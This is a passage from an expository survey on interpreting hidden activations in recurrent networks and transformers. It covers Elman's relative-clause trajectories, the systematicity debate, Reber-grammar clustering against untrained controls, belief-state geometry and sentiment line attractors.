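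The separation of subjects from objects in this figure is based on about three points, all of them occurrences of "boy". All three sentences begin with that noun, so their subjects share a single point if the network started each sentence in the same state. Only two of the sentences have an object.

The verbs are even weaker evidence, because there is only one from each class, and three different words will give three different points in any network, trained or not. Their order is also weak evidence. "Sees", which can take an object, lies between "chases", which must, and "walks", which cannot, but unless three points lie exactly on a line, one can always find an axis that puts any chosen one of them in the middle. The later account describes the verbs as lying along an axis that cuts across components 1 and 3, and the freedom to choose such an axis makes this ordering easy to find.

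The other three verbs would have made a much better test of whether the network encodes verb classes. If it does, "feeds" should be close to "chases", "hears" to "sees" and "lives" to "walks". The 1991 grammar is unusually well suited to this test because, in its simple sentences, any subject can come before any verb that agrees with it. If the verbs had grouped by class after the same subject, the preceding words could not have been the reason. In 1990 the verb classes differed in their subjects, so earlier words could have produced some of the grouping in the tree. Elman calls his three sentences samples, which suggests that he looked at more, but he gives no results for the other verbs.

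### Relative clauses along components 1 and 11

The best-known plots from the study show four sentences in the plane of components 1 and 11:

- a simple sentence: "boy chases boy"
- a relative clause after the object: "boy chases boy who chases boy"
- a relative clause after the subject: "boy who chases boy chases boy"
- a relative clause inside another one: "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy"

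In the first sentence, the subject is at the lower left, the verb above it and further left, and the object near the upper middle. The main clauses of the other sentences follow roughly the same path. Elman reports that a relative clause repeats this pattern further left and slightly lower, and that it lies closer to the noun it modifies. In the last sentence, the second relative clause is shifted from the first in much the same way. In 1995 he described the paths of such sentences as somewhat like spirals.

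Elman concluded that the displacement lets the network systematically encode how deeply a clause is embedded. The encoding was imprecise and degraded after about three levels. Predictions suffered more for sentences with a clause in the middle, where the network has to return to an earlier subject, than for sentences like the last one, where each new clause comes at the end and nothing earlier affects what can follow.

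He saw an advantage in this gradual decline. A network that reserved separate units for each subject would handle a fixed number of them and then fail altogether. People's limits are less abrupt and depend on the meaning of the sentence. Elman notes that "the planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded" is easier to understand than "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", although the two have the same structure.

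Some of the repeated pattern would appear without learning. The relative clauses in these sentences contain the same words as the main clauses, and, as in the 1990 network, a word makes the same contribution to the hidden activations wherever it occurs (leaving out f again). Two clauses with the same verb and object will therefore trace similar shapes, shifted by whatever differs in the context, even if the weights are random. The shift can change within the clause, because a shift of *s* at the verb becomes U*s* at the object. In a network that halves every difference at each step, a shift of 4 at the verb would be 2 at the object. A constant shift would suggest that training had adjusted U to preserve it, but Elman describes the displacements only in general terms.

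A very short memory could also separate the clauses in these examples. In all four sentences, the word before the main verb is "boy" and the word before a relative verb is "who". Any network whose activations carry a trace of the previous word will put the two kinds of "chases" in different places, whether or not it represents clauses at all. Comparing the main verb of "boy chases boy" with the relative verb of "boy who boy chases chases boy" would remove this difference, since "boy" comes directly before both. Elman plotted relative clauses with their own subject along component 2, but he did not show any in the plane of components 1 and 11.

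The separation of the two relative clauses in the last sentence does require a longer memory. At the verb of each clause, the last four words are "chases boy who chases", and the sequences differ only in the word before these four. So the hidden activations carried a trace from four words back. Elman points out that the network did not need this trace, since the same words can follow in both places. He mentions similar results by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, whose network also kept details of how it had reached a state even when its task did not require them. He suggests that this is a general property of simple recurrent networks.

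That makes it harder to call the displacement a code for depth. If these networks retain traces of context whether they need them or not, we should expect some displacement, and finding it does not show that the network uses it. Sentences with nested subjects could show whether it does, because correct agreement in them depends on depth. Elman says these are the sentences where performance suffers when the representation degrades, which fits his interpretation, but he gives no figures for either the degradation or the errors.

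### Two components out of 70

Choosing which components to plot raises a separate problem, because a pattern may appear in some plots by chance. With 70 components, there are 70 × 69 / 2 = 2,415 planes for plotting a sentence. If a pattern had a 1% chance of appearing in each plane, it would be expected in about 24 of them. The planes share components, so they are not independent, but this does not change the expected number. Elman writes that the role of component 2 became apparent when he examined the trajectories along various dimensions. He does not say how many he examined, or what he would have counted as a failure to find the pattern.

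This matters more for results on component 11 than for those on components 1 to 4, which anyone would look at first. Component 11 has less variance than any of the ten before it. Plotting programs usually stretch each axis to fill the figure, which makes a small movement along component 11 look as large as a big one along component 1.

Searching for a pattern is fine if one then tests it on data not used in the search. Elman did something like this for the relative clauses. He reports that the trajectory pattern appeared in all sentences with the same grammatical form. If he checked this after choosing the plane, it is good evidence that the pattern did not arise by chance, but it does not rule out that the pattern reflects repeated words and short-range context. The result would be more convincing with the number of sentences and some measure of how closely their paths matched.

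### Whether the plotted directions affect the prediction

Even a pattern in the activations that holds for every sentence may have no effect on the output. Elman recorded and plotted the activations but changed nothing in the running network, so his evidence only shows which differences in activation accompany which sentences.

The network's design shows why this gap matters. The 70 hidden units reach the output only through the second of the 10-unit layers in Elman's diagram. Each of those 10 units takes one weighted sum of the 70 hidden values, so the current prediction depends on at most 10 sums. The hidden activations can therefore move along at least 60 perpendicular directions without changing that prediction, though such movement can still affect later predictions through the context units. PCA does not distinguish these directions from the ones that affect the current prediction.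 Elman could have calculated how far components 2 and 11 change the 10 sums, or shifted the activations along component 2 after "boy who boys chase" to see whether the predicted verb became plural, but he reports neither test.

The agreement sentences show why Elman warned that later layers may combine the components in a non-linear way. After "boy who boys", the next verb must be plural, whatever the number of the first noun. One word later, after "boy who boys chase", the next verb must agree with the first noun. The paths for singular and plural first nouns differ on component 2 at both positions, but the difference should affect the prediction only at the second. If the output were a linear function of the hidden activations, the same difference along component 2 would add the same amount to the output each time. The effect of component 2 must therefore depend on other components, such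 as one that distinguishes nouns from verbs, or else other components must cancel it where the first noun's number is irrelevant. A plot of component 2 alone doesn't show when the network uses the value stored there.

### The dispute over constituents

Elman's interest in relative clauses came partly from a philosophical argument against networks as models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thoughts have constituents, as sentences do, which such models seemed to lack. The symbol "Mary" is literally a part of the symbol "John loves Mary", and mental processes can operate on the parts. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes down expressions, and whenever it has written one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The second is a network in which a node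 labelled "A and B" activates a node labelled "A". Only the label "A and B" has parts, and the network would work the same way if someone changed the labels.

Their main evidence is what they call systematicity. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if both thoughts are made of the same parts in a different arrangement. If each thought is a separate node, a mind could have one without the other, just as someone who learns a language from a phrase book can memorise one phrase and not the next.

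Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading a thought over many units does not give it meaningful parts. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by activating the features *John-as-subject*, *loves* and *Mary-as-object*. It would then activate the same six features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" as for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", so it could not distinguish the two thoughts. Adding a separate feature for every combination of person, role and relation would take about as many features as a language has sentences. If a network did build its representations out of parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it had merely implemented a classical symbol system in different hardware.

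The relative-clause plots are directly relevant to the example with six features. A sentence with two clauses has two verbs, and the network must keep track of which subject goes with which verb. Elman proposed that it does this by position in the space of activations. "Boy" produces different vectors in a main clause and in a relative clause, and the difference indicates which clause the word is in. A set of features that can only be on or off cannot represent such gradations.

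The network never has the whole path of a displaced trajectory, although the path looks like a constituent in the figure, where the entire clause is visible at once as a smaller copy of the main clause. At each word, the network has one activation vector, which replaces the one before. The points for "boy", "who" and "chases" appear together in the figure because Elman saved them. Later processing can use only what remains of those words in the current vector.

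Elman proposes that words are cues that move the network from one state to the next, and he denies that understanding a sentence means assembling stored words into a structure. He compares the process to opening a combination lock. Each number moves the lock to a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it. When the lock opens, the numbers are "present" only in the sense that they brought it to that state. Elman calls the open state functionally compositional, a term he borrows from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, because it reflects a particular sequence of events without containing the elements as parts. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because a lock has one correct combination, while the network accepts many sentences.

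In 1995 Elman took this further and treated words as operators on the network's state. On this view, the vector that follows "boy" is better described as the result of processing "boy" than as a representation of it. The rules of grammar are in the weights, which determine how each word changes the network's current state.

The lock example shows that a system without parts can respond to structure, since the order of the numbers matters. It is less useful for explaining what can be recovered afterwards. An open lock shows that somebody entered the right numbers, but a mechanism that had to report the second number would need some trace of it. A person who has understood "boy who chases girl sees dog" can say who chased whom. The prediction task does not require the network to retain this once the relative clause is over, and none of Elman's plots tests whether it does. He acknowledges that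 the study does not deal with meaning at all.

Elman also differs from Fodor and Pylyshyn on nesting, presenting the decline after about three levels as a realistic feature of the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn regard human limits of this sort as limits of memory that leave knowledge of the language intact. People can often handle a harder sentence when they have more time, or pencil and paper. One can add memory to a classical computer without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes its connections, so what the network has learned can't be clearly separated from how much it can hold.

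### How systematic the network was

Both sides agree that the network has no literal parts, so an easier question to answer is whether it behaves as systematically as people do. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, judged Elman's relative-clause experiment, first described in a 1989 report, by how new its test sentences were. Hadley distinguished three degrees of systematicity. A network is weakly systematic if it can process new sentences after training on every word in every grammatical position. A quasi-systematic network can also process new sentences with embedded clauses, provided that each word has occurred in the same role in a simple sentence. Strong systematicity requires the network to handle a word in a position where it never occurred in training.

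Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic. A child at the zoo who learns the word "otter" from "this is an otter" can then say that the otter is chasing another one, without ever having heard the word as a subject. He found no reason to credit Elman's network with more than weak systematicity, because 10,000 simple sentences with ten nouns and twelve verb forms would almost certainly put every word in every position. There are 440 possible simple sentences, which supports his claim. He also objected that no child hears 10,000 simple sentences, five times over, before hearing a relative clause.

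Hadley also noted that Elman does not say whether the test sentences were more deeply nested than the training sentences. Using more deeply nested test sentences would have been a good test of whether the network had learned a general rule. Hadley thought, based on the examples, that training probably stopped at two levels. But the longest training sentence had 16 words, enough for four clauses like "who chases boy", so the decline after about three levels may have begun at depths included in the network's training.

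Simple recurrent networks may still be capable of more. In Elman's 1998 experiment with "boy", a different network learned to predict the word as an object after meeting it only as a subject, which is close to what Hadley asked for. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, also replied to Hadley with a network they described as strongly systematic. But these results describe how other networks behaved on other tasks, so one cannot use them to interpret the 1991 trajectories.

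Garson (1997), in *Syntax in a dynamic brain*, distinguishes realists about syntax, who hold that syntactic structures have causal powers in cognition, from instrumentalists, who hold that these structures may be useful for describing cognition but influence it no more than the equations of physics influence the planets. Garson uses this distinction against people who argue for a language of thought, but it also applies to Elman's figure. A relative clause drawn as a displaced copy of the main clause may describe well where the activations go, whether or not the displacement affects the network's predictions. To show that it does, one would have to shift the activations by that amount in the middle of a sentence and find that the network then predicted the words that belong in the other clause.

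## Networks trained on a known grammar, and the same patterns before training

Elman judged his plots by eye, without an independent list of the states the network should distinguish. For a small enough language, one can list every state that matters for prediction and check whether the activation vectors group by state. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) did this with a simple recurrent network and a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used to study how people learn sequences.

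### The Reber grammar

The grammar is a finite-state machine, a set of nodes joined by arrows that each carry a letter. To generate a string, one starts at node 0 and follows arrows at random, writing down each arrow's letter, until reaching node 5.

| Node | Possible next letters |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T (to node 1) or P (to node 2) |
| 1 | S (back to node 1) or X (to node 3) |
| 2 | T (back to node 2) or V (to node 4) |
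| 3 | X (to node 2) or S (to node 5) |
| 4 | P (to node 3) or V (to node 5) |
| 5 | None, the string ends |

Every letter appears on two arrows, so the current letter is not enough to predict the next one. In "TXXVV", the first X leads to node 3, where X or S can follow, and the second leads to node 2, where T or V can follow.

The network had only three hidden units. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained it to predict the next letter on 60,000 random strings from the grammar, and counted a letter as predicted if its output unit rose above 0.3. By this standard, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical test strings. Of 130,000 strings of random letters, 260 happened to be grammatical, and the network accepted exactly those 260.

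They then recorded the hidden activations after each letter in a small set of strings and clustered them by Euclidean distance. The vectors grouped by node, whatever the current letter, so strings ending in V and in S shared a cluster if both had reached node 5. Within each cluster, the vectors divided further by the path to the node. At node 5, for example, the endings "VV", "PS" and "SXS" were separate. Knowing the path to node 5 doesn't help prediction, because only the end of the string can follow.

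A network with 15 hidden units learned the grammar just as well, and faster, but the clusters in its tree matched the nodes less closely. Only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The vectors for nodes 1, 2 and 3 were split among clusters according to the letter that led to the node. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call the close match in the smaller network the exception rather than the rule. Three units leave little room for redundant detail, so training forces the vectors for one node together. A researcher who had only the 15-unit tree might have wrongly concluded that the network had half learned the grammar.

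With only three units, some networks also ended up with almost identical activations for nodes 1 and 3, which allow the same next letters, X and S. These networks could not tell the first X in a string from the second.

### Clusters in a network with random weights

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, argued that such clusters do not show what training has achieved. He ran all the Reber strings of up to eight letters through an untrained recurrent network with two hidden units and random weights. When he clustered the hidden activations, they formed clear groups according to the last two letters.

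Grouping the strings by their last two letters also sorts them by node. The table above allows 18 different two-symbol endings, if the marker for the beginning of a string counts as a symbol, and each ending leads to only one node. For instance, "TX" always leads to node 3 and "XX" to node 2. A network that keeps only a trace of the last two symbols can therefore have clusters that each belong to a single node. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery about the training of recurrent networks was "a property independent of its training".

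This is too strong a claim about the three-unit network, because the two trees differ in their upper branches. In Kolen's tree, endings with the same last letter mostly cluster together, so "TS" is near "XS", even though S leads to node 1 in one case and node 5 in the other. In the trained network, strings that have reached the same node cluster together even when their last letters differ. Random weights can group strings that end alike, but nothing about them would group strings that end differently and require the same prediction. Kolen acknowledged that the prediction task forces a network to arrange its clusters so that the output layer can use them.

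Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, an earlier conference paper, had already followed this rearrangement through training. They used a smaller grammar with 12 training strings and clustered the activations at three points:

- Before training, each letter had its own cluster, which was already subdivided by the letters before it.
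- After 100 passes through the training strings, letters that called for similar predictions had moved together. The traces of earlier letters had almost gone, and the first S in a string gave nearly the same activations as the second.
- After 700 passes, the two S's had separated again. The second S now clustered with the second V, which also predicts the end of the string.

Training first removed most of the path information that the random network already had, and later brought back the part that helped with prediction. A tree from the finished network alone would have shown none of this. The untrained and trained trees sort the same strings on different principles, so the untrained tree should not be treated as a weaker version of the trained one.

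### Why an untrained network groups strings by their endings

Kolen's explanation is that each letter moves the network's state by a fixed rule, and that in a typical network these rules shrink distances. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound. Write f_a for the rule that takes the hidden activations before letter a to those after it. Suppose that some number C below 1 satisfies

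|f_a(x) − f_a(y)| ≤ C |x − y|

for every letter a and any two states x and y. If two strings end with the same *s* letters, the same *s* rules apply to both, and each multiplies the distance between them by at most C. The states can't have been further apart to begin with than the diagonal of the space. For N units with values between 0 and 1, this is √N, so

final distance ≤ C^s · √N

In a network with N = 16 and C = 0.5, the largest possible distance between two hidden states is 4. Two strings that share their last five letters lead to states at most 0.5⁵ × 4 = 0.125 apart, however different their earlier letters were. After ten shared letters, the limit is about 0.004.

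Whether C is below 1 depends on the weights. The squashing function in these networks has a slope of at most 1/4, so distances must shrink if the context weights stretch every difference by a factor of less than 4. Tiňo and colleagues started their networks with weights between −0.5 and 0.5. With 16 units and weights spread evenly over that range, C is typically slightly more than 0.5. The bound does not cover every untrained network, because large random weights can stretch differences by a factor of 4 or more.

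It guarantees that strings with the same ending lie close together, but not that strings with different endings lie apart. The clusters are separate only if different letters also send the network to regions that don't overlap, as they did in Kolen's example.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had measured the same fading directly. They gave untrained networks with random weights the same letter repeatedly until the activations stopped changing to two decimal places. This took an average of three repetitions in networks with three hidden units and eight in networks with 15. A larger untrained network can keep a visible trace of its earlier input for several steps.

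### How well an untrained network can predict

A Markov model predicts the next symbol from a limited number of recent symbols, and clusters of strings with the same ending amount to such a model. To test how well it predicts, Tiňo and colleagues ran a training sequence through a network whose weights were random and stayed fixed. They sorted the hidden activations into up to 300 clusters, counted which symbols followed each cluster, and used these counts to predict a new sequence.

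They chose a language that should be hard for such a method. Each string is a series of 1s and 2s followed by its mirror image, with 3 replacing 1 and 4 replacing 2, as in "122443". Predicting the second half requires the whole first half in reverse order, so no fixed number of recent symbols is enough for strings of every length. The scores below are for 16-unit networks, averaged over ten runs. A score of 0 would mean perfect prediction, and giving all four symbols equal probability scores 1.

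| Predictor | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.68 |
| Best variable-memory Markov model | 0.62 |
| Trained networks | 0.52 |
| Best attainable | 0.477 |

(A variable-memory Markov model looks further back only where this improves its predictions.)

The untrained clusters achieved about 61% of the possible improvement over blind guessing, and the trained networks achieved about 92%. The trained networks also beat the best Markov model. This is better evidence of learning than any tree, because it means the networks used more than the recent symbols such a model can use.

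On a second data set, from the fluctuations of a laser, training added much less. The untrained clusters scored 0.17, better than the best Markov model's 0.20, and training improved the score only to 0.14. Looking only at the final score would overstate the effect of training, because random weights and a table of counts do nearly as well. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained recurrent network with both baselines.

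### The number trajectories again

By this bound, if C = 0.5 in an untrained network, the three shared words "who boys chase" in Elman's two long sentences would shrink the difference between the two states to an eighth or less of its original size. Elman's paths nevertheless stay apart along component 2. The plot suggests that training preserved the difference, but Elman did not measure the contraction.

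Training does not always preserve such differences. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues point out that if two sequences require the same predictions throughout a shared middle part, training pushes their hidden activations together there, which can erase the information needed to predict the end. They showed this with strings that begin with T or P, pass through a version of the Reber grammar, and end with the letter they began with. When the middle part followed the same probabilities after T and after P, the network predicted the final letter correctly in 75% of strings, even after 900,000 training strings. They then trained it on strings in which one choice in the middle was more likely after T and another after P. The network predicted the final letter correctly every time when tested on strings without this difference.

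Elman's grammar helps in a similar way. The number of the first noun matters at the main verb and also straight after "who", where a verb may come next ("boy who chases", "boys who chase"). Training therefore encouraged the network to keep the number available at that earlier point too.

An untrained control would show how far the paths converge with the starting weights alone. With 70 hidden units, some difference between the paths might well survive three words, so the comparison should measure how much it shrinks. Random networks with weights as large as the trained network's would also be a useful control. If their paths also stayed apart, the size of the weights would be enough to explain Elman's plot, and there would be less reason to think that training had set up a particular direction for number.

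### Clusters and true states in later networks

The Reber results concern one grammar and a few networks. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, trained 1,950 recurrent networks, including Elman's design and more recent ones, to recognise 74 artificial languages. Fifty-nine of the languages are regular, meaning that a finite-state machine can describe them. The other 15, such as a language of correctly nested brackets, are context-free and also need a stack.

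For each network, they checked whether every cluster of hidden activations contained only one of the true machine's states. They tried several clustering methods, including *k*-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of centres. For the regular languages, they analysed the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. The *k*-means clusters met this condition in only 49 networks when there were as many clusters as states, but in 783 (58%) when there were eight times as many. Most networks thus had several clusters for one state, as the 15-unit Reber network did.

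Using more clusters makes a perfect match easier to get but less informative. One method separated the states in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it sometimes needed more than a thousand clusters, and Muškardin and colleagues note that it hardly grouped the vectors.

Some of the matches cannot come from a trace of recent symbols. One of the languages consists of strings in which each of two symbols occurs an even number of times, so changing a string's first symbol changes the machine's final state, however long the string is. For a network trained on this language, *k*-means with four clusters per state matched the machine perfectly. Contraction would instead bring together strings that differ only in their first symbol.

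Muškardin and colleagues do not report the same analysis for a set of random networks, but they followed some networks through training and found that the clusters matched the states better as accuracy rose. Among the trained networks for regular languages, the more accurate ones had less mixing of states within clusters (the correlation between accuracy and mixing was −0.80).

Clustering worked much worse for context-free languages. *K*-means with eight clusters per state matched the states perfectly in at most 16 of 600 networks, under 3%, and accuracy was unrelated to cluster quality. Clustering may be the wrong tool here, because a stack can hold arbitrarily many different contents and a short list of states can't describe what the network needs to track. Even logistic regression, which had the true states as labels, separated them perfectly in only about 7% of cases, compared with 91%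 for regular languages. Muškardin and colleagues expect natural language to be harder still, but they could not test this without a true machine for English.

### Readable features in random transformers

Researchers now often analyze a transformer's activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. To judge whether a direction is meaningful, they ask a language model to describe the words on which the direction is active, then test whether the description predicts where it is active in other text. Readers can easily take a high score as evidence that the transformer has learned the described concept.

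*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. One version used the weights from before training. Another replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Elman's trajectories lack a matched control of this kind.

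The descriptions scored similarly for trained and random models, particularly at the larger sizes. Their scores fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. In a random transformer, the same word always enters as the same vector, so a direction can be active only on the word "bread" without any learning, and such a direction is easy to describe correctly.

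Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones the directions tended to stay tied to one or a few words. This resembles the Reber networks, which grouped their activations by letter before training and by prediction afterwards. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores fail to show that SAEs find anything extra in a trained transformer, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

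### Beliefs about a hidden process

The letters so far always identify the current node of the Reber grammar. In many processes the hidden state remains uncertain, and a predictor can at best assign a probability to each possible state, a distribution called a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers learn to represent belief states.

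One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps for ever: write 0, write 1, write a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each step a probability of 1/3. Suppose that the first digit is 1. The "write 1" step would always produce it and the random step would do so half the time, so the odds are two to one that it came from "write 1". The next step is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and "write 0" with probability 1/3. If a second 1 follows, it must have been the random digit, and the next digit is certain to be 0. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and T(x) is the table of chances of moving between states while producing symbol x, the new belief is

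η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

When a process has three hidden states, each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on one such process, Mess3, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal. They then used linear regression to find the directions in the 64-dimensional residual stream that best matched the true beliefs. The activations projected onto these directions closely reproduced the fractal.

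A fractal alone would be weak evidence, because Kolen's random networks also produce fractals, as repeatedly applying a few shrinking rules in different orders generally does. The more important test is whether each input lands at the right point. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and repeated the regression, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. Their original result changed little when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern also emerged gradually during training rather than being present from the start.

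A second process allowed a stricter test, because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later symbols. Distances between the transformer's representations followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) more closely than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The belief states appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers, and not in the final layer alone.

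This is stronger evidence than a cluster tree or a PCA plot, because the theory fixes in advance where each point should be. But it shows only that the information is present in linear form. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the transformer uses it to update its beliefs. The method also needs the true beliefs as labels, which nobody has for natural text. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, and interprets attention as the mechanism that moves information about beliefs between positions in a transformer.

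In a follow-up study, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes at once, merging their outputs into a single symbol at each step. Each process had three latent dimensions. A transformer could track every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. Shai and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance, which the theory predicts to be 135 for the combined form and 10 for the separate one. The count fell during training to about 10, although the model had 120 dimensions available, and a model with 480 gave similar results. Explained variance has a clear interpretation here because the count could be compared with two predictions and tracked during training.

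Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated directions to its activations at each step. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained only on this text learned to track the active direction. A linear readout of the transformer's activations identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was generated.

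Jerpelea then averaged the small transformer's activations for each of the eight states and ran a PCA on the averages. In the plane of the first two components, the averages formed a ring in the correct order. Tony Plate's objection to Elman's averages also applies here. Just after a change from state 2 to state 3, for example, the activations still carry traces of state 2. Since the states on either side of 3 are always 2 and 4, these traces pull each average towards its neighbours, which is enough to produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change of state, the ring disappeared from the first two components.

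A more targeted search still found the circle. Jerpelea fitted a circle to the eight averages in each of the 2,520 possible circular orders, and the true order fitted best. That order did not stand out in a transformer trained on unaltered text, or in one trained on text where the direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. The effect is modest, however. The circle explained 38% of the variance among the averages, compared with the 2/7, or about 29%, expected for eight averages with no structure.

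In large pretrained models nobody knows the hidden states in advance, so researchers look for shapes that resemble beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for groups of SAE directions whose activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can also arise when the directions cover different ranges of a single variable without representing a mixture of possibilities. The study therefore tested whether a point's position within the shape helped to predict the text, and whether changing that position changed the model's output. Only one group passed both tests.

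## Recurrent networks trained on real text: sentiment and verb agreement

Researchers who study networks trained on English text have no list of true states to compare against, so they must check their plots in some other way. Two studies from 2019 found ways to do this. One ran PCA on networks that classify reviews, then used the networks' update rules to explain the resulting plots. The other compared activations from word to word in a language model and removed single units to see which ones its predictions depended on. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most work on language, but researchers now ask similar questions about them.

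### A running verdict

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a review is positive or negative. Each network classifies a review using a weighted sum of its hidden activations after the last word. They trained a standard recurrent network and three designs with gates, which are multipliers that control how much of its old value a unit keeps, on each of three data sets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is an LSTM (long short-term memory), the best-known gated design, which classified 95.05% of the Yelp test reviews correctly.

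Plots of single units over the course of a review looked inscrutable. PCA on all the hidden activations from 1,000 test reviews revealed a much simpler structure, with the first two or three components explaining about 90% of the variance. An untrained LSTM's activations on the same reviews varied along many more directions, so the simpler structure came from training.

The hidden state starts each review near the middle of the plane of the first two components. Words like "amazing" move it towards one end, words like "horrible" move it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. The path looks like a running total of the evidence. But a plot of visited states doesn't show what keeps the total in place during a long run of neutral words, or whether the network would hold any value equally well.

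### Fixed points and linearisation

Write the network's update as h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)). A fixed point is a state h\* that the update leaves alone when there is no input:

F(h\*, 0) = h\*

A network that only had to store "positive" or "negative" could manage with two fixed points. A running total needs a whole line of them, one for each value it might have to hold. The state should also return to the line if something pushes it off sideways. Such a line is known as a line attractor, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for one as follows:

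1. Measure how far a state moves in one step without input, using q(h) = (1/N) |h − F(h, 0)|², where N is the number of hidden units.
2. Start from a state the network visited while reading reviews. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the state itself to make q as small as possible.
3. Accept the result as an approximate fixed point if q is below 10⁻⁸.
4. Repeat from many other starting states.

This gave about 500 points for each network design. In the plane of the first two components, the points lay along a curve whose main direction matched the network's output weights, so moving along the curve changes the predicted sentiment. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network at states chosen at random from those it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

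The next stage, linearisation, replaces F near a fixed point with its best linear approximation. If Δh is the distance from the fixed point, then

Δh(t) ≈ J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t)

J_rec is a table of how much each unit's next value changes when each unit's current value changes slightly. J_inp does the same for the input. A word's effect on the state *k* steps later is then J_rec multiplied *k* times into J_inp x. Along an eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the effect by λ, so it shrinks to about 37% of its size after

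τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

words. With λ = 0.999 this takes about 1,000 words, and 84% of the effect of a review's first word survives a review of 175 words, the average on Yelp. With λ = 0.99, 17% survives. With λ = 0.5 the effect is gone after a handful of words. The LSTM had one direction with a τ of around 1,000 words and two with around 100, while the rest faded faster. Only these few directions could carry evidence from the beginning of a review to the end.

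For the slowest direction, λ is close to 1 and the lasting effect of a word reduces to

r (ℓ · J_inp x)

where r and ℓ are the right and left eigenvectors of J_rec. The part in brackets is a single number, the amount that the word adds to the total, and r is the direction in which the state moves. At every fixed point, the number had one sign for positive words and the other for negative words, and it was near zero for neutral ones. The direction r ran along the line of fixed points. This explains how a word like "delicious" changes the verdict, using quantities that come from the weights. PCA uses only the recorded states.

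Linearisation also explains why PCA worked so well here. Suppose that each word pushes the state by a random amount with variance 1 along two directions, independently of the other words. After T words, the variance along a direction with eigenvalue λ is

1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … = (1 − λ^(2T)) / (1 − λ²)

For T = 175 this is about 148 if λ = 0.999 and 1.3 if λ = 0.5. Each word's input is equally large along both directions, but the direction with λ = 0.999 retains it for longer and so has over a hundred times the variance. When a task consists of adding things up, its main quantity will therefore appear in the first component. There is no reason to expect this for a task like agreement, where the network must hold one small fact for a few words.

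The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of around 10%, but the errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem was the approximation rather than linear models in general. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in nearly all combinations of network design and data set. The main exception was a standard recurrent network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

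### "Not bad"

A running total ignores word order, as does a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. Such a classifier scored 93.37% on Yelp, less than two points below the LSTM, and scored higher than all four networks on IMDB. The line attractor can therefore account for most of the networks' accuracy, but not for what the gated networks gained on Yelp by using word order.

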